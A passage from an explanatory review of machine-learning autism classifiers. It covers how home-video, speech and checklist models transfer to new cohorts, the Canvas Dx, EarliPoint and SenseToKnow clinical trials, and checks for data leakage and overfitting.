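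They scored the models with F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| New boys, same language and task | 0.59 to 0.89 |
| Same boys, a different task | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Boys speaking the other language, same task | 0.40 and 0.45 |

Both models in the middle row had F1 scores close to what they would have got by flagging every recording as autistic. Autistic boys made 288 of the 610 Danish recordings, so flagging every recording would give a positive predictive value of 47 percent, a sensitivity of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.64. One model scored slightly above that and the other slightly below, though both beat the F1 of about 0.49 expected from tossing a coin. They did this badly even though the test included boys from the training data, whose voices a model might have recognised. The boys and recording conditions had not changed, so the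 change of task is the likely cause of the poor scores.

In some tests across languages, the models misclassified every autistic boy. Language may not be the only cause. The Danish and American recordings came from different studies, so the equipment probably differed too, and the American boys were somewhat older, although comparing only boys of similar ages did not improve the results. Danish and English are closely related, so the models might do even worse on a more distant language such as Mandarin.

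The method's performance also varied when the team retrained it for each dataset. Scores for new boys in the same study ranged widely, from 0.59 to 0.89, and the test sets were small, one with only 18 boys. The models showed little ability to classify the few recordings the team had of girls.

### Home videos in the United States and Bangladesh

Home-video classifiers can use viewers' answers to questions about the child instead of the footage itself. In 2018, Tariq and colleagues applied eight existing models to such answers for 162 American videos, 116 of them showing autistic children. The models, including those from the shortened instruments described earlier, had been trained on examiners' scores on the ADOS and ADI-R.

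All eight models still detected at least 94 percent of the autistic children, but only three correctly classified more than half of the non-autistic children. One had a specificity of 97 percent on clinic score sheets and 0 percent on the videos, where it flagged every child. In the clinic, an examiner sets tasks that give a child the chance to point, share or pretend, but a two-minute video may contain no such chance. A rater may then score the behaviour as absent, which would push every child's score towards autism. The best model, a logistic regression with five features, had 94.5 percent sensitivity and 77.4 percent specificity.

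Tariq and colleagues also trained a new model on the video answers themselves. Its AUROC was 0.93 on held-out data and 0.86 on 49 videos from a later collection. Accuracy fell from 87.7 percent to 75.5 percent (interval 62 to 85 percent).

The way the data were divided may have raised the first score. Three raters scored each of the 176 videos, giving 528 sets of answers. If the researchers split these sets at random rather than by child, the same child could have been in both the training and the test data. Age may also have raised the score, because the autistic children in the main collection averaged 4 years 10 months and the others 2 years 11 months. In the later collection the gap was only six months. The 0.86 is probably the better estimate for American children, although the comparison children there were not difficult cases from a clinic either.

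Applying the classifiers to children in Bangladesh was much harder. For *Detecting Developmental Delay and Autism Through Machine Learning Models Using Home Videos*, Tariq, Fleming and colleagues (2019) collected 159 videos through a children's hospital in Dhaka. The children were all under about four years old, and 55 had autism, 50 had speech and language conditions and 54 had typical development. The raters were Americans who spoke no Bengali.

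| Model trained on | Held-out videos, same country | Videos from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| American videos | 94.2% | about 54% |
| Bangladeshi videos | 84.4% | 72.5% |

Tariq and colleagues sometimes use "accuracy" to mean AUROC, so these percentages could be either. The American model failed in both cases, because an AUROC of 0.54 is close to chance and an accuracy of 54 percent is worse than the 65 percent achieved by calling every Bangladeshi child non-autistic. The Bangladeshi model's 72.5 percent would be a moderate AUROC, but as an accuracy it would be no better than calling every American child autistic, which is right for 72 percent of them.

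The models trained on clinic score sheets transferred better to Bangladesh than the model trained on American videos. The best of them had an AUROC of 0.75 there, compared with 0.92 for the best on American videos. They were trained on data from far more children than the video model was.

Language probably contributed to the losses. Models trained on American videos relied more on repetitive speech and social participation, which are hard to judge when the rater does not speak the child's language. Models trained on Bangladeshi videos relied more on eye contact. Tariq and colleagues expected that raters who shared the children's language and culture would prevent the losses, but did not test this. The comparison group also differed. The American models were trained to separate autism from typical development, but nearly a third of the Bangladeshi children had a speech or language condition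 instead.

The study's AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.85 for Bangladesh come from new models trained and cross-validated on the Bangladeshi videos, so they do not measure transfer. The first model separated typical children from all the others, and the second separated autism from speech and language conditions. Family income could have influenced the first result, because 26 percent of typical children's families earned more than 30,000 taka, compared with 96 percent of autistic children's families and 80 percent of families of children with speech and language conditions.

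### A ten-question checklist in Poland

The Q-CHAT-10 is a checklist of ten questions about a toddler, such as whether the child points at things or follows a parent's gaze. Each answer scores 0 or 1, and a total above three is a positive result. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* (Sollis, Wall and Washington, 2025) reports on models trained on 1,054 toddlers from New Zealand and 506 from Saudi Arabia, then tested on 252 Polish toddlers. Clinicians had diagnosed 135 of the Polish children as autistic using the ADOS-2, the ADI-R and DSM-5.

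The training labels were circular because they came from the checklist's own total. An earlier version of the study by Sollis, Wall and Washington, *Evaluating Multicultural Autism Screening for Toddlers Using Machine Learning on the QCHAT-10*, includes models that used all ten questions plus age, sex and family history. When these models were trained on data from either New Zealand or Saudi Arabia and tested on data from the other, their AUROCs rounded to 1.00. Adding up the answers would have given the same result. Only the test on Polish data compared predictions with a clinician's judgement.

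| Model | AUROC in Poland | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, all questions | 0.94 | 79% | 91% |
| Saudi Arabia, all questions | 0.93 | 77% | 92% |
| Poland, all questions (cross-validated) | 0.94 | 87% | 89% |
| New Zealand, four questions | 0.85 | 79% | 80% |
| Saudi Arabia, four questions | 0.87 | 74% | 85% |
| Poland, four questions (cross-validated) | 0.91 | 84% | 90% |

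When given all ten questions, the foreign models ranked Polish children as well as a model trained on Polish data. Their sensitivity had been 98 to 100 percent in earlier tests, but those tests measured agreement with the checklist rather than with clinicians, so the fall to below 80 percent in Poland does not measure a loss caused by the new population. Since the models had mostly learned to add up the ten answers, their success in Poland is good evidence for the checklist but weak evidence that machine learning transfers.

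The four-question models were at greater risk of losing accuracy in new populations, because their questions were chosen using the training data. Their cutoffs also worked poorly on other cohorts. Sollis and colleagues lowered the New Zealand model's cutoff to detect more autistic children and checked it on the Saudi data. Specificity stayed at 71 percent there but was 50 percent in Poland.

Both shortened models kept the questions on pretend play, following a gaze and simple gestures. An Italian study of the full 25-question version, *Use of Machine Learning to Investigate the Quantitative Checklist for Autism*, selected 14 questions, eight of which are in the Q-CHAT-10. Fourteen questions drawn at random would include eight or more of those ten about 6 percent of the time, so the overlap is only modest evidence of agreement.

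All the Polish comparison children were developing typically, so none had the language delay or attention problems that make diagnosis hard in a clinic.

### Why some inputs travel better

Classifiers may transfer better to new cohorts when their inputs are human judgements about behaviour, because a parent's answer about pointing does not depend on the microphone, camera or room. Most of the speech results and the Polish checklist result support this explanation. The Taiwanese and Bangladeshi results do not, because those classifiers transferred less well even though parents or raters had supplied the judgements. A better explanation would also account for differences between the populations.

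| Move | Change in measurement | Change in people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-question checklist, to Poland | Language | Clinical diagnoses, but typical controls | AUROC 0.93–0.94, equal to a local model |
| American videos, to later American videos | Little | Groups closer in age | AUROC 0.93 to 0.86 |
| Autism or ADHD, to an online survey | Shorter, online form | ADHD group no longer mostly siblings | AUROC 0.965 to 0.82 |
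| SRS, community to clinic | None apparent | Different case mix | Sensitivity from at least 91% to 65% |
| Speech, to another task | Task | None | F1 0.60 and 0.66, against 0.64 for flagging everyone |
| Speech, to another language | Language, probably equipment | Different boys | F1 0.40–0.45 |
| American videos, to Bangladesh | Raters could not follow the speech | Children with speech and language conditions | 94% to about 54% |

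Classifiers lost little performance when neither the measurement nor the mix of people changed much. A change in either could cause a large drop, and the two clearest drops, for speech across languages and video in Bangladesh, involved both. This explanation fits the cases partly because it was written after the results were known, and the scores are not on the same scale. Researchers could test it by running the Q-CHAT-10 models in a clinic where the non-autistic toddlers have other delays. If the explanation is right, the models should wrongly flag many more children there.

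A model trained on a large sample can still perform worse in a new cohort. The medical-history model that Onyango and colleagues describe lost about 0.1 in AUROC in independent validation, although it came from a database study of 30,660 people, half of them autistic, according to HealthDay's *machine learning model can predict autism spectrum disorder* (2024). It also used answers about a person's background rather than raw recordings.

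New home-video classifiers still appear without a test on an independent cohort. On 20 November, Rasool and Washington (2026) published one based on 100 videos from a single app, half of them of autistic children. Software judged the facial expressions in each frame, and human annotators replaced its judgements where it was unsure. When annotators replaced the judgements for 597 of 1,000 frames, the AUROC was 0.76 in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 0.54 for the software alone.

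With 50 children in each group, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.67 to 0.85 around the 0.76. The researchers call the findings exploratory. All the videos came from the same app, and the comparison children were neurotypical. A test on videos from other sources, including children with ADHD or language delay, would change both the measurement and the population.

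## Prospective clinical studies and approved devices

Two autism classifiers have been tested in prospective trials in American clinics and are now on the market. Canvas Dx combines questionnaires with home videos, and EarliPoint tracks where a child looks. Researchers at Duke University have also tested a tablet app, SenseToKnow, on toddlers at routine check-ups. Once every child is counted, the results are well below the near-perfect scores from research datasets, but they give a much better idea of what a family could expect.

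### What an archived cohort leaves out

Most existing cohorts consist of people with complete data and a settled diagnosis. They usually exclude uncertain cases, unusable recordings and families who withdrew partway through before anyone runs the classifier. Researchers running a prospective study have to account for all of these.

The model must also be frozen beforehand, and the clinicians must diagnose without seeing its output. Suppose a classifier is right for 70 of the 80 children whose diagnosis is clear and for 10 of another 20 who could reasonably receive either diagnosis, an accuracy of 80 percent. If the clinicians see its output and follow it whenever they are unsure, the classifier will match all 20 uncertain diagnoses and appear 90 percent accurate.

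### The Canvas Dx trial

Canvas Dx is made by Cognoa, Dennis Wall's company, and Sollis and colleagues trace it to the shortened diagnostic instruments of 2012. A parent answers a five-minute questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. A doctor answers another set of questions, which takes about ten minutes. An algorithm built from many small decision trees combines the answers and returns a result of positive for autism, negative, or indeterminate.

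Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, reported the trial that supported the device's authorisation. Several of the researchers worked for Cognoa. Between August 2019 and June 2020 they enrolled 711 children aged 18 to 72 months at 14 sites. None of the children had an autism diagnosis, but a parent or clinician was worried about each child's development. Only 425 completed both the device's steps and a specialist assessment, partly because the pandemic closed nine sites.

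A specialist diagnosed each child using DSM-5 criteria, a second specialist reviewed the case independently, and a third decided if they disagreed. The specialists did not know the device's result. They found that 122 children were autistic, 263 had another developmental or behavioural condition, and only 40 had neither.

| Device result | Autistic | Other condition | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
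| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

The device gave a positive or negative result for 135 of the 425 children and no result for the other 290 (68 percent). Among the 135, sensitivity was 98.4 percent (63 of 64) and specificity was 78.9 percent (56 of 71). Of all 425 children, the device classified 119 correctly (28 percent) and 16 incorrectly.

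### How withholding results raises accuracy

Suppose a test's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, averaging 0 in non-autistic children and 1.5 in autistic children. With a cutoff halfway between, the test is right for 77 percent of each group. Suppose it instead gives no result for anyone who scores between 0 and 1.5. Half of the autistic children score above 1.5 and 7 percent score below 0, so the test is right for 50 out of every 57 it classifies, or 88 percent. The test is no better at telling the groups apart. Its accuracy rises because it gives no result for the 43 percent of children who are hardest to classify.

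The Canvas Dx figures therefore depend on how the 290 children are counted.

| Children without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| Counted as negative | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Counted as positive | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| All counted as errors | 51.6% | 18.5% |

Megerian and colleagues give the last row as the device's performance if it could not withhold results. That is too pessimistic, because a device forced to answer would be right about some of the 290 children whose results it withheld. Tossing a coin for each of them would give an overall sensitivity of about 75 percent and a specificity of about 57 percent.

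It is fairer to treat the three results as a score, with "indeterminate" in the middle, which gives an AUROC of 0.77 over all 425 children, counting ties as half. The algorithm's underlying graded score would probably do somewhat better. Even so, 0.77 is much closer to the results of the better brain-scan classifiers than the 98 percent sensitivity suggests, although the comparison children here were much harder to tell from autistic ones.

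Withholding results is still a reasonable design. A doctor can also be unsure, and a child without a result can go to a specialist as before. Megerian and colleagues agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the positive predictive value should be above 65 percent and the negative predictive value (the share of children cleared who are not autistic) above 85 percent. They then used earlier data to set cutoffs to meet these minimums. The accuracy figures are misleading only when reported without the share of children who got no result.

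The device also withholds results more often for some groups than others. It gave no result for 79 of the 106 children with ADHD and 56 of the 68 with a speech-sound disorder.

### When specialists disagree

In the Canvas Dx trial, the second specialist disagreed with the first on the diagnosis of 21 percent of the children. The third specialist sided against the first in 57 percent of those disputes, or about 12 percent of all the children. The first diagnosis therefore matched the reference standard for only 88 percent of the children, even though it was one of the votes that determined the standard.

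Some of the device's errors may be errors in the reference standard. For five of its 15 false positives, one specialist had judged the child to be autistic. Disagreement between specialists is another reason to doubt near-perfect scores, because a classifier that scores 99 percent against a single clinician's diagnoses agrees with that clinician more often than a second specialist probably would.

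Among autistic children, the first specialist was completely certain of the diagnosis for 71 percent of those the device flagged and 64 percent of those for whom it gave no result. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the device gave no result more often for children the specialists found hard to diagnose. Megerian and colleagues do not report sensitivity and specificity separately for the children whose diagnoses were disputed.

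### EarliPoint and the children experts were unsure about

EarliPoint shows a toddler about ten minutes of films of other children playing together and records where the toddler looks. Ami Klin and Warren Jones of the Marcus Autism Center in Atlanta developed the method and founded a company, EarliTec Diagnostics, to sell it.

*Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023), the eye-tracking device's main trial, enrolled 499 children aged 16 to 30 months at six specialist centres. The staff who ran the device did not know the diagnoses, and the clinicians did not know the device's results. The device produced a result for 475 children (95 percent), of whom 221 were autistic.

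Overall sensitivity was 71.0 percent and specificity 80.7 percent. Among the 335 children whose diagnosis the experts considered certain, sensitivity was 78.0 percent and specificity 85.4 percent. Only one set of counts fits these percentages and their confidence intervals, so the results for the other 140 children can be calculated.

| Children | Autistic children flagged | Non-autistic children cleared |
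|---|---|---|
| All 475 | 157 of 221 (71%) | 205 of 254 (81%) |
| Diagnosis certain | 117 of 150 (78%) | 158 of 185 (85%) |
| Diagnosis uncertain | 40 of 71 (56%) | 47 of 69 (68%) |

The device was only moderately better than chance for children whose diagnoses were uncertain, the group for whom a clinician would most want help. Some of the experts' diagnoses in this group are probably wrong, which would lower the score of even a good test.

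Earlier studies of the method had reported better results. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reported a sensitivity of 81.9 percent and a specificity of 89.9 percent in the 719 children used to develop the test, and 80.6 and 82.3 percent in another 370. In the trial, they fell further, to 71.0 and 80.7 percent. These drops are small compared with those of many classifiers in earlier sections, so EarliPoint is one of the better examples of a result that held up in new children.

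### SenseToKnow at routine check-ups

The SenseToKnow app plays short films on a tablet while the front camera records the child's gaze, facial movements, head movements, blinking and response to their name. The child then plays a game of popping bubbles on the screen. The app computes 23 measurements from the recordings and the game.

Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, used it with 475 toddlers at ordinary check-ups in four Duke primary-care clinics, so their sample is closer to the general population than those of the other two trials. Clinicians eventually diagnosed 49 as autistic and 98 with developmental or language delay, and the researchers counted the other 328 as neurotypical.

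Perochon and colleagues enrolled the children prospectively, but they trained the algorithm on these same children, scored it by cross-validation, and chose the cutoff that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. The results are therefore an internal validation in a realistic sample, not a test of a frozen model.

| Comparison | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic and neurotypical | 0.90 | 87.8% | 80.8% |
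| Autistic and all other children | 0.86 | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Autistic and delayed but not autistic | 0.83 | 80.1% | 74.6% |

The diagnoses were also less thorough than in the other trials. The researchers offered a full assessment only to children who had a positive screening questionnaire or whose parents or doctor were concerned. For the rest, they checked health records up to the age of four. If the questionnaire, the parents, the doctor and the app all missed an autistic child who had no diagnosis by that age, the study counted the child as correctly classified as not autistic, which may have raised the measured sensitivity. Adding the questionnaire to the app raised the AUROC to 0.97, but that figure is partly circular because the questionnaire result helped determine who was assessed.

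Withholding some results raised sensitivity and specificity, as it did with Canvas Dx. Perochon and colleagues retrained the model 1,000 times and measured how often each child's classification stayed the same. When they kept only the 251 children with the most consistent classifications, out of 377 autistic and neurotypical children, sensitivity was 91.4 percent and specificity was 93.1 percent.

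Specificity was 53.6 percent in Black children, compared with 82.7 percent in white children. The sample included only 28 neurotypical Black children, 13 of whom were wrongly flagged, but the gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

### Autism and ADHD together

Catherine Lord and her colleague Wilson raised the concern that apps like SenseToKnow might detect developmental differences in general rather than autism. Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by using the app with 183 children aged three to eight (*Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children*). Of these children, 53 were autistic, 48 had ADHD, 41 had both and 41 had neither.

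After correction for multiple tests, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 measurements and ADHD with none. No measurement differed between autistic children with and without ADHD. This is good evidence that ADHD does not hide the average differences the app detects.

Aikat and colleagues write that they did not design the study to test whether the app can diagnose an individual child, and the results are not evidence that it can. One of the clearest differences between autism and ADHD was how closely a child's gaze followed a conversation, which averaged 0.31 in autistic children and 0.47 in children with ADHD (standard deviations 0.21 and 0.15, Cohen's *d* about 0.9). That measurement alone would classify about 67 percent of children correctly. Combining all 23 measurements might classify more of them correctly, but the study did not test this.

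The autistic children also had an average developmental quotient (a measure similar to IQ) of 83, compared with 108 in the ADHD group. The analysis did not adjust for this, so some of the differences may reflect general development. The headline of Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) overstates the study's findings.

### Prevalence and positive predictive value

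A parent whose child tests positive wants to know how likely the child is to be autistic, which is the positive predictive value. This value changes with prevalence, and a test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, used on 1,000 people, illustrates by how much.

| | Half are autistic | 3 percent are autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic people | 500 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 27 |
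| Non-autistic people | 500 | 970 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 97 |
| Positive predictive value | 450 / 500 = 90% | 27 / 124 = 22% |

The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds of autism after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 3 to 97 become 27 to 97. Most research datasets have roughly equal groups, so a positive predictive value from such a dataset doesn't apply to screening. *Quest for autism biomarkers faces steep statistical challenges* (Brock and Brock, 2016) gives an example in which the positive predictive value falls from 81 to 6 percent when the share of autistic people falls from half to 1 in 68.

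EarliPoint flagged 71 percent of autistic children and 19.3 percent of non-autistic children in its trial, a ratio of about 3.7. Of the children it flagged, 76 percent were autistic. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 3 percent of children were autistic, about 10 percent of flagged children would be autistic.

Perochon and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 40.6 percent for SenseToKnow, compared with 14.6 percent for a standard questionnaire in an earlier primary-care study of more than 25,000 children. This comparison makes the app look better than it is. The 40.6 percent excludes the 98 children with delays, and including them lowers it to 32.5 percent. Autism was also much more common in the sample than in the general population, and the researchers calculate a value of 8.8 percent at a prevalence of 2 percent. The app's advantage over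 the questionnaire is its higher sensitivity, 88 percent against 39 percent, although the two figures come from different studies that looked for missed cases in different ways.

### Referred children instead of healthy volunteers

Testing only children who already worry a parent or doctor raises the prevalence of autism in the tested group, which helps raise the positive predictive value. But Brock and Brock point out that researchers can't calculate the new value from the higher prevalence and the old sensitivity and specificity, because the non-autistic children also differ from those in the earlier tests.

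In the Canvas Dx trial, specificity differed with the comparison group. Among children who got a result, the device gave a negative result to all 14 who had no developmental condition, but to only 42 of the 57 who had a condition other than autism. Specificity was 100 percent in the first group and 74 percent in the second, so a study with only typically developing controls would have reported the higher figure.

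Suppose 300 of 1,000 referred children are autistic. A test with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would flag 270 of them and 70 of the other children, for a positive predictive value of 79 percent. If specificity fell to 75 percent because the other children had language delay or ADHD, the test would flag 175 of those children and its positive predictive value would drop to 61 percent. Sensitivity can also change, as EarliPoint's results for certain and uncertain diagnoses show.

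The seven interview questions that Wall and colleagues chose and the retinal classifier from Seoul scored close to 100 percent partly because their datasets left out kinds of children that the three clinical studies included. No device in those studies scored as high on all the children tested.

### Routine use in 2025 and 2026

Cognoa changed Canvas Dx's cutoffs in 2023 so that it would give a result for more children. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis of 254 children for whom clinicians had prescribed the device. It gave a result for 63.0 percent of them, with a positive predictive value of 92.4 percent, up from 80.8 percent in the trial. The increase was mostly because more of these children were autistic, about 55 percent compared with 29 percent in the trial. Specificity hardly changed. Specialists made the reference diagnoses from the same questionnaires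 and videos the device used, without examining the children, so any misleading information would have affected both the device's results and the diagnoses they were compared with.

Two further studies followed the device into clinics.

| Study | Children | Autistic | Given a result | Agreement with clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Missouri | 80 | 60% | 53% | 42 of 42 |
| Specialist clinic, Washington DC | 28 | 68% | 79% | 20 of 22 |

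*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025), which Cognoa sponsored, reports perfect agreement between the device's results and the clinicians' diagnoses. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the clinicians saw the device's output before they made the diagnosis. It also covers 40 positive results and only two negative ones, because the device gave no result for 30 of the 32 non-autistic children. A specificity of two out of two has a 95 percent confidence interval from 34 to 100 percent.

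The second study, *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026), appeared in November. Resnik and colleagues work at Children's National Hospital and George Washington University, so their study is the closest to an outside evaluation. Among the children who got a result, the device flagged 16 of the 17 who were autistic and correctly ruled out autism in four of the five who were not. With so few non-autistic children, the confidence interval for specificity runs from 38 to 96 percent. The clinicians were again not blinded, which the paper acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

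These studies are useful evidence that families and clinics can manage the device. They add little to the 2022 trial's evidence on the device's accuracy, and that trial is the only one of the three studies above with an independent, blinded assessment of each child.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA authorised Canvas Dx in 2021 through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. It cleared the device again in 2025 through the 510(k) route, which is for devices equivalent to one already on sale. Clinicians are meant to use it only as an aid to their own judgement, in children aged 18 to 72 months with signs of developmental delay.

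EarliPoint received its first clearance in 2022 and another for a tablet version in July 2023, and *Digital Mental Health* also lists clearances in 2025 and 2026. As of 2023, it was authorised for use in specialist clinics with children aged 16 to 30 months, according to *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning*. These reviews report no comparable authorisation for SenseToKnow. *App Characteristics and Accuracy Metrics of Available Digital Biomarkers for Autism* classed it as a research app in 2023, and Aikat and colleagues were still using it for research in 2026.

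### The case for the devices and the case against

The makers' main argument for these devices is that patients wait too long for a diagnosis. Resnik and colleagues' clinic had a waiting list of more than 12 months. Megerian and colleagues cite an estimate that primary-care doctors make only about 1 percent of American autism diagnoses, leaving nearly all of them to a small number of specialists. If a device could settle even a third of cases in primary care, the wait would shorten for everyone else.

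The makers also present the devices as aids. Klin told The Transmitter (*Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies*, 2023) that EarliPoint should supplement experienced clinicians, not replace them. A separate eye-tracking study supports combining eye tracking with clinicians' judgment. In *Eye-Tracking Biomarkers and Autism Diagnosis in Primary Care*, Keehn, Monahan and colleagues (2024) tested 146 young children and found that eye tracking alone had a sensitivity of 78 percent and a specificity of 77 percent. Adding the primary-care clinician's diagnosis and certainty raised these to 91 and 87 percent.

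Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, a paediatrician at the University of Alberta, told The Transmitter that EarliPoint had not been evaluated as a screening test, and that existing instruments do better. He cited the ADOS module for toddlers, with sensitivity and specificity of 80 to 90 percent. That comparison somewhat favours the ADOS, because clinicians often use its result to make the diagnosis against which its accuracy is measured. Zwaigenbaum acknowledged that EarliPoint is easier to administer and needs no specialised clinical training.

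It is also unclear how much time Canvas Dx saves. In Sohl and colleagues' study, children got a diagnosis after a median of 14 days, while nearby specialist centres reported waits of 180 to 264 days. But the seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism in primary care and had been doing so with a 20-minute observation test. Most of the saving probably came from diagnosing the children without referring them, which these doctors could have done without the device. Three of the seven agreed that it saved them time, and four were unlikely to recommend it in place of further observation when it gave no result. One of the Washington specialists found that it confirmed diagnoses without changing them, and thought it might help less specialised clinicians more. Testing that would require doctors without autism training to assess similar children with and without the device, and a blinded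 specialist to check both sets of diagnoses.

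## Checks that expose overfitting and leakage, and how often they are done

Few autism classifiers are ever tested in a blinded clinical trial. For the rest, reviewers, rival teams and careful readers have to judge the reported accuracy from the paper, along with the code and data if they are available. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, and none of them finds every fault.

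### Tracing the people and the split

An auditor should first find out who recruited the autistic people and the controls, in which years, what equipment was used to collect their data, and who diagnosed them. This needs only careful reading, and it is the check most likely to reveal a confounder such as the two examination rooms in Seoul. It also reveals labels that researchers calculated from the same questionnaire answers the model uses. The check fails when the paper omits these details. *rs-fMRI and machine learning for ASD diagnosis* (Santana, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 55 articles on resting-state scans, and only two of those articles listed which ABIDE participants they had used.

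Next, an auditor can look for people who appear twice by correlating the connection tables of every pair of participants (7,140 pairs for 120 people) and inspecting the closest matches. This can find repeat scans even when one person has two ID numbers, because two scans of the same person usually resemble each other more than scans of two different people do. Siblings are harder to find this way, so the auditor also needs family records.

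Everything recorded from one person must go on the same side of the split. The auditor should list the ID numbers the model received for training and testing, and look for any that appear in both. Reading the methods section is not enough. The retracted gene classifier's paper described separate training and test sets, but its code put most of the test people in the training set. Splitting the data by person does not control for confounders.

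### Preprocessing on training people only

Many steps before training use patterns in the data, including filling in missing values, rescaling, choosing features and harmonising sites. Some researchers also balance the groups by creating synthetic participants similar to real ones. If they do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, near-copies of test participants can end up in the training set.

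An auditor can check for all of these by deleting the test participants from the data, rerunning the preprocessing, and comparing the training participants' processed values and the list of chosen features with the originals. Any change means the test participants influenced the training data.

Chen's anatomical classifier is an example of the correct procedure. Scanners differ in image brightness, so Chen matched each scan's brightness values to a reference distribution. In every round, Chen calculated that reference from the training scans alone and applied it unchanged to the test scans.

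The deletion test misses decisions that researchers made earlier, such as picking a brain atlas because it had worked well on the same people.

### Nested cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation gives too high a score if researchers try several settings, such as different numbers of connections to keep, and report the best one. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using one loop to choose the settings and another to measure accuracy.

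1. Divide the 120 people into ten outer groups of 12, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 108 people into five inner groups.
3. For each of the 12 settings, preprocess and train on four inner groups and score the fifth. Repeat until each inner group has been scored once. This takes 12 × 5 = 60 models.
4. Pick the setting with the best average inner score, and use it to preprocess and train one model on all 108 people.
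5. Score that model once on the 12 people set aside.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other nine outer groups, and average the ten outer scores.

The whole procedure trains 610 models. The best of the 12 inner scores is inflated because it was picked for being the highest, but the team discards it. The team chooses the setting without using data from the 12 people in the outer group.

Chen used the same design with five outer groups and kept all data from each scanning site in one group, so the outer score also measured performance at new sites.

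The settings chosen may differ between outer rounds, so the average score measures the whole procedure rather than one finished model. Nested cross-validation can't correct for choices made outside the loops. If the team sees an outer score of 68 percent, switches to another atlas and starts again, the outer groups have become part of the tuning. Nested cross-validation also doesn't remove the effect of a confounder that is present in both the inner and outer groups.

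### Shuffled diagnoses

In a permutation test, researchers randomly shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, repeat the entire analysis, and record the score. Doing this many times shows what scores the analysis produces when the diagnoses are unrelated to the data.

Suppose a classifier is right for 60 percent of 120 people, and 28 of 999 shuffled runs do at least as well. The p-value is

p = (28 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.029

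The formula adds 1 to each number because the real arrangement of diagnoses is one of the possible arrangements. The p-value can therefore never be zero, and with 500 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

Itahashi and colleagues used 500 shuffles to test their Japanese classifier. After each shuffle they trained 100 new classifiers, 50,000 in all, and applied them to the five outside cohorts. The real classifier did significantly better in every cohort, including the children, where its AUROC was only 0.66. A small p-value means a score is unlikely to be due to chance, but the score may still be too low to be useful.

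Shuffling the diagnoses can also reveal leakage. If the groups are equal in size and accuracy after shuffling averages well above 50 percent, something in the analysis is leaking. This works only if researchers shuffle before the first step that uses the diagnoses. Ordinary shuffling can't detect a confounder such as site, but the within-site shuffling described earlier can help.

### A model without the brain data

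An auditor should also look for the score of a model given only background data, such as the one that reached an AUROC of 0.615 on ABIDE. This check misses unrecorded confounders, and outsiders often lack the data to run it. Fewer than half of the articles that Santana and colleagues pooled gave the participants' average age, and only a fifth gave their average IQ.

### A sealed test set

Researchers can also set some people's data aside before any analysis and score the finished model on it once. This reveals overfitting from every choice made while developing the model, including undocumented ones. If the researchers change the model after seeing the score and test it again, the test is no longer independent. It is safer for someone else to hold the data, as the organisers of the 2018 competition did.

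When a study is small, a sealed test set leaves fewer people for training and gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If a study of 120 people sets aside 24 and the model classifies 23 of them correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 80 to 99 percent. The people set aside also come from the same source as the rest, so they share its confounders.

### Intervals and calibration

Every score, including sensitivity and specificity, should have a confidence interval, but the interval cannot reveal a systematic error. If a model's score is wrong because of data leakage, testing more people with the same leakage only narrows the interval around the wrong score.

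An auditor should also check calibration. If a model gives 50 people a probability of about 80 percent, about 40 of them should be autistic. If only 30 are, the model is overconfident, even if it ranks people well. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. In a sample where half the people are autistic, a model that gives everyone a probability of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish autistic people from non-autistic people.

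Calibration also depends on how common autism is among the people tested. Suppose a well-calibrated model trained on equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic people gives someone an 80 percent probability of being autistic, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 30 percent of patients are autistic, the odds become 4 × 30/70, or 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63 percent. Developers therefore have to recalibrate a model for the place where clinicians will use it.

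### A frozen model in other hands

The last check is external validation by another team, which reveals most confounders, as well as overfitting and leakage from any cause. It does not identify the cause of a poor result, and a confounder that is also present in the new cohort can still produce a good result, as ancestry probably did for the 2012 gene classifier.

### An invented study that reports 98 percent

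A hospital team scans 60 autistic people and 60 controls on one scanner in the same months. The team calculates 19,900 connections for each person, keeps the 50 that differ most between the groups, and then cross-validates a support vector machine. The classifier labels 118 of the 120 people correctly, or 98 percent, with a confidence interval from 94 to nearly 100 percent.

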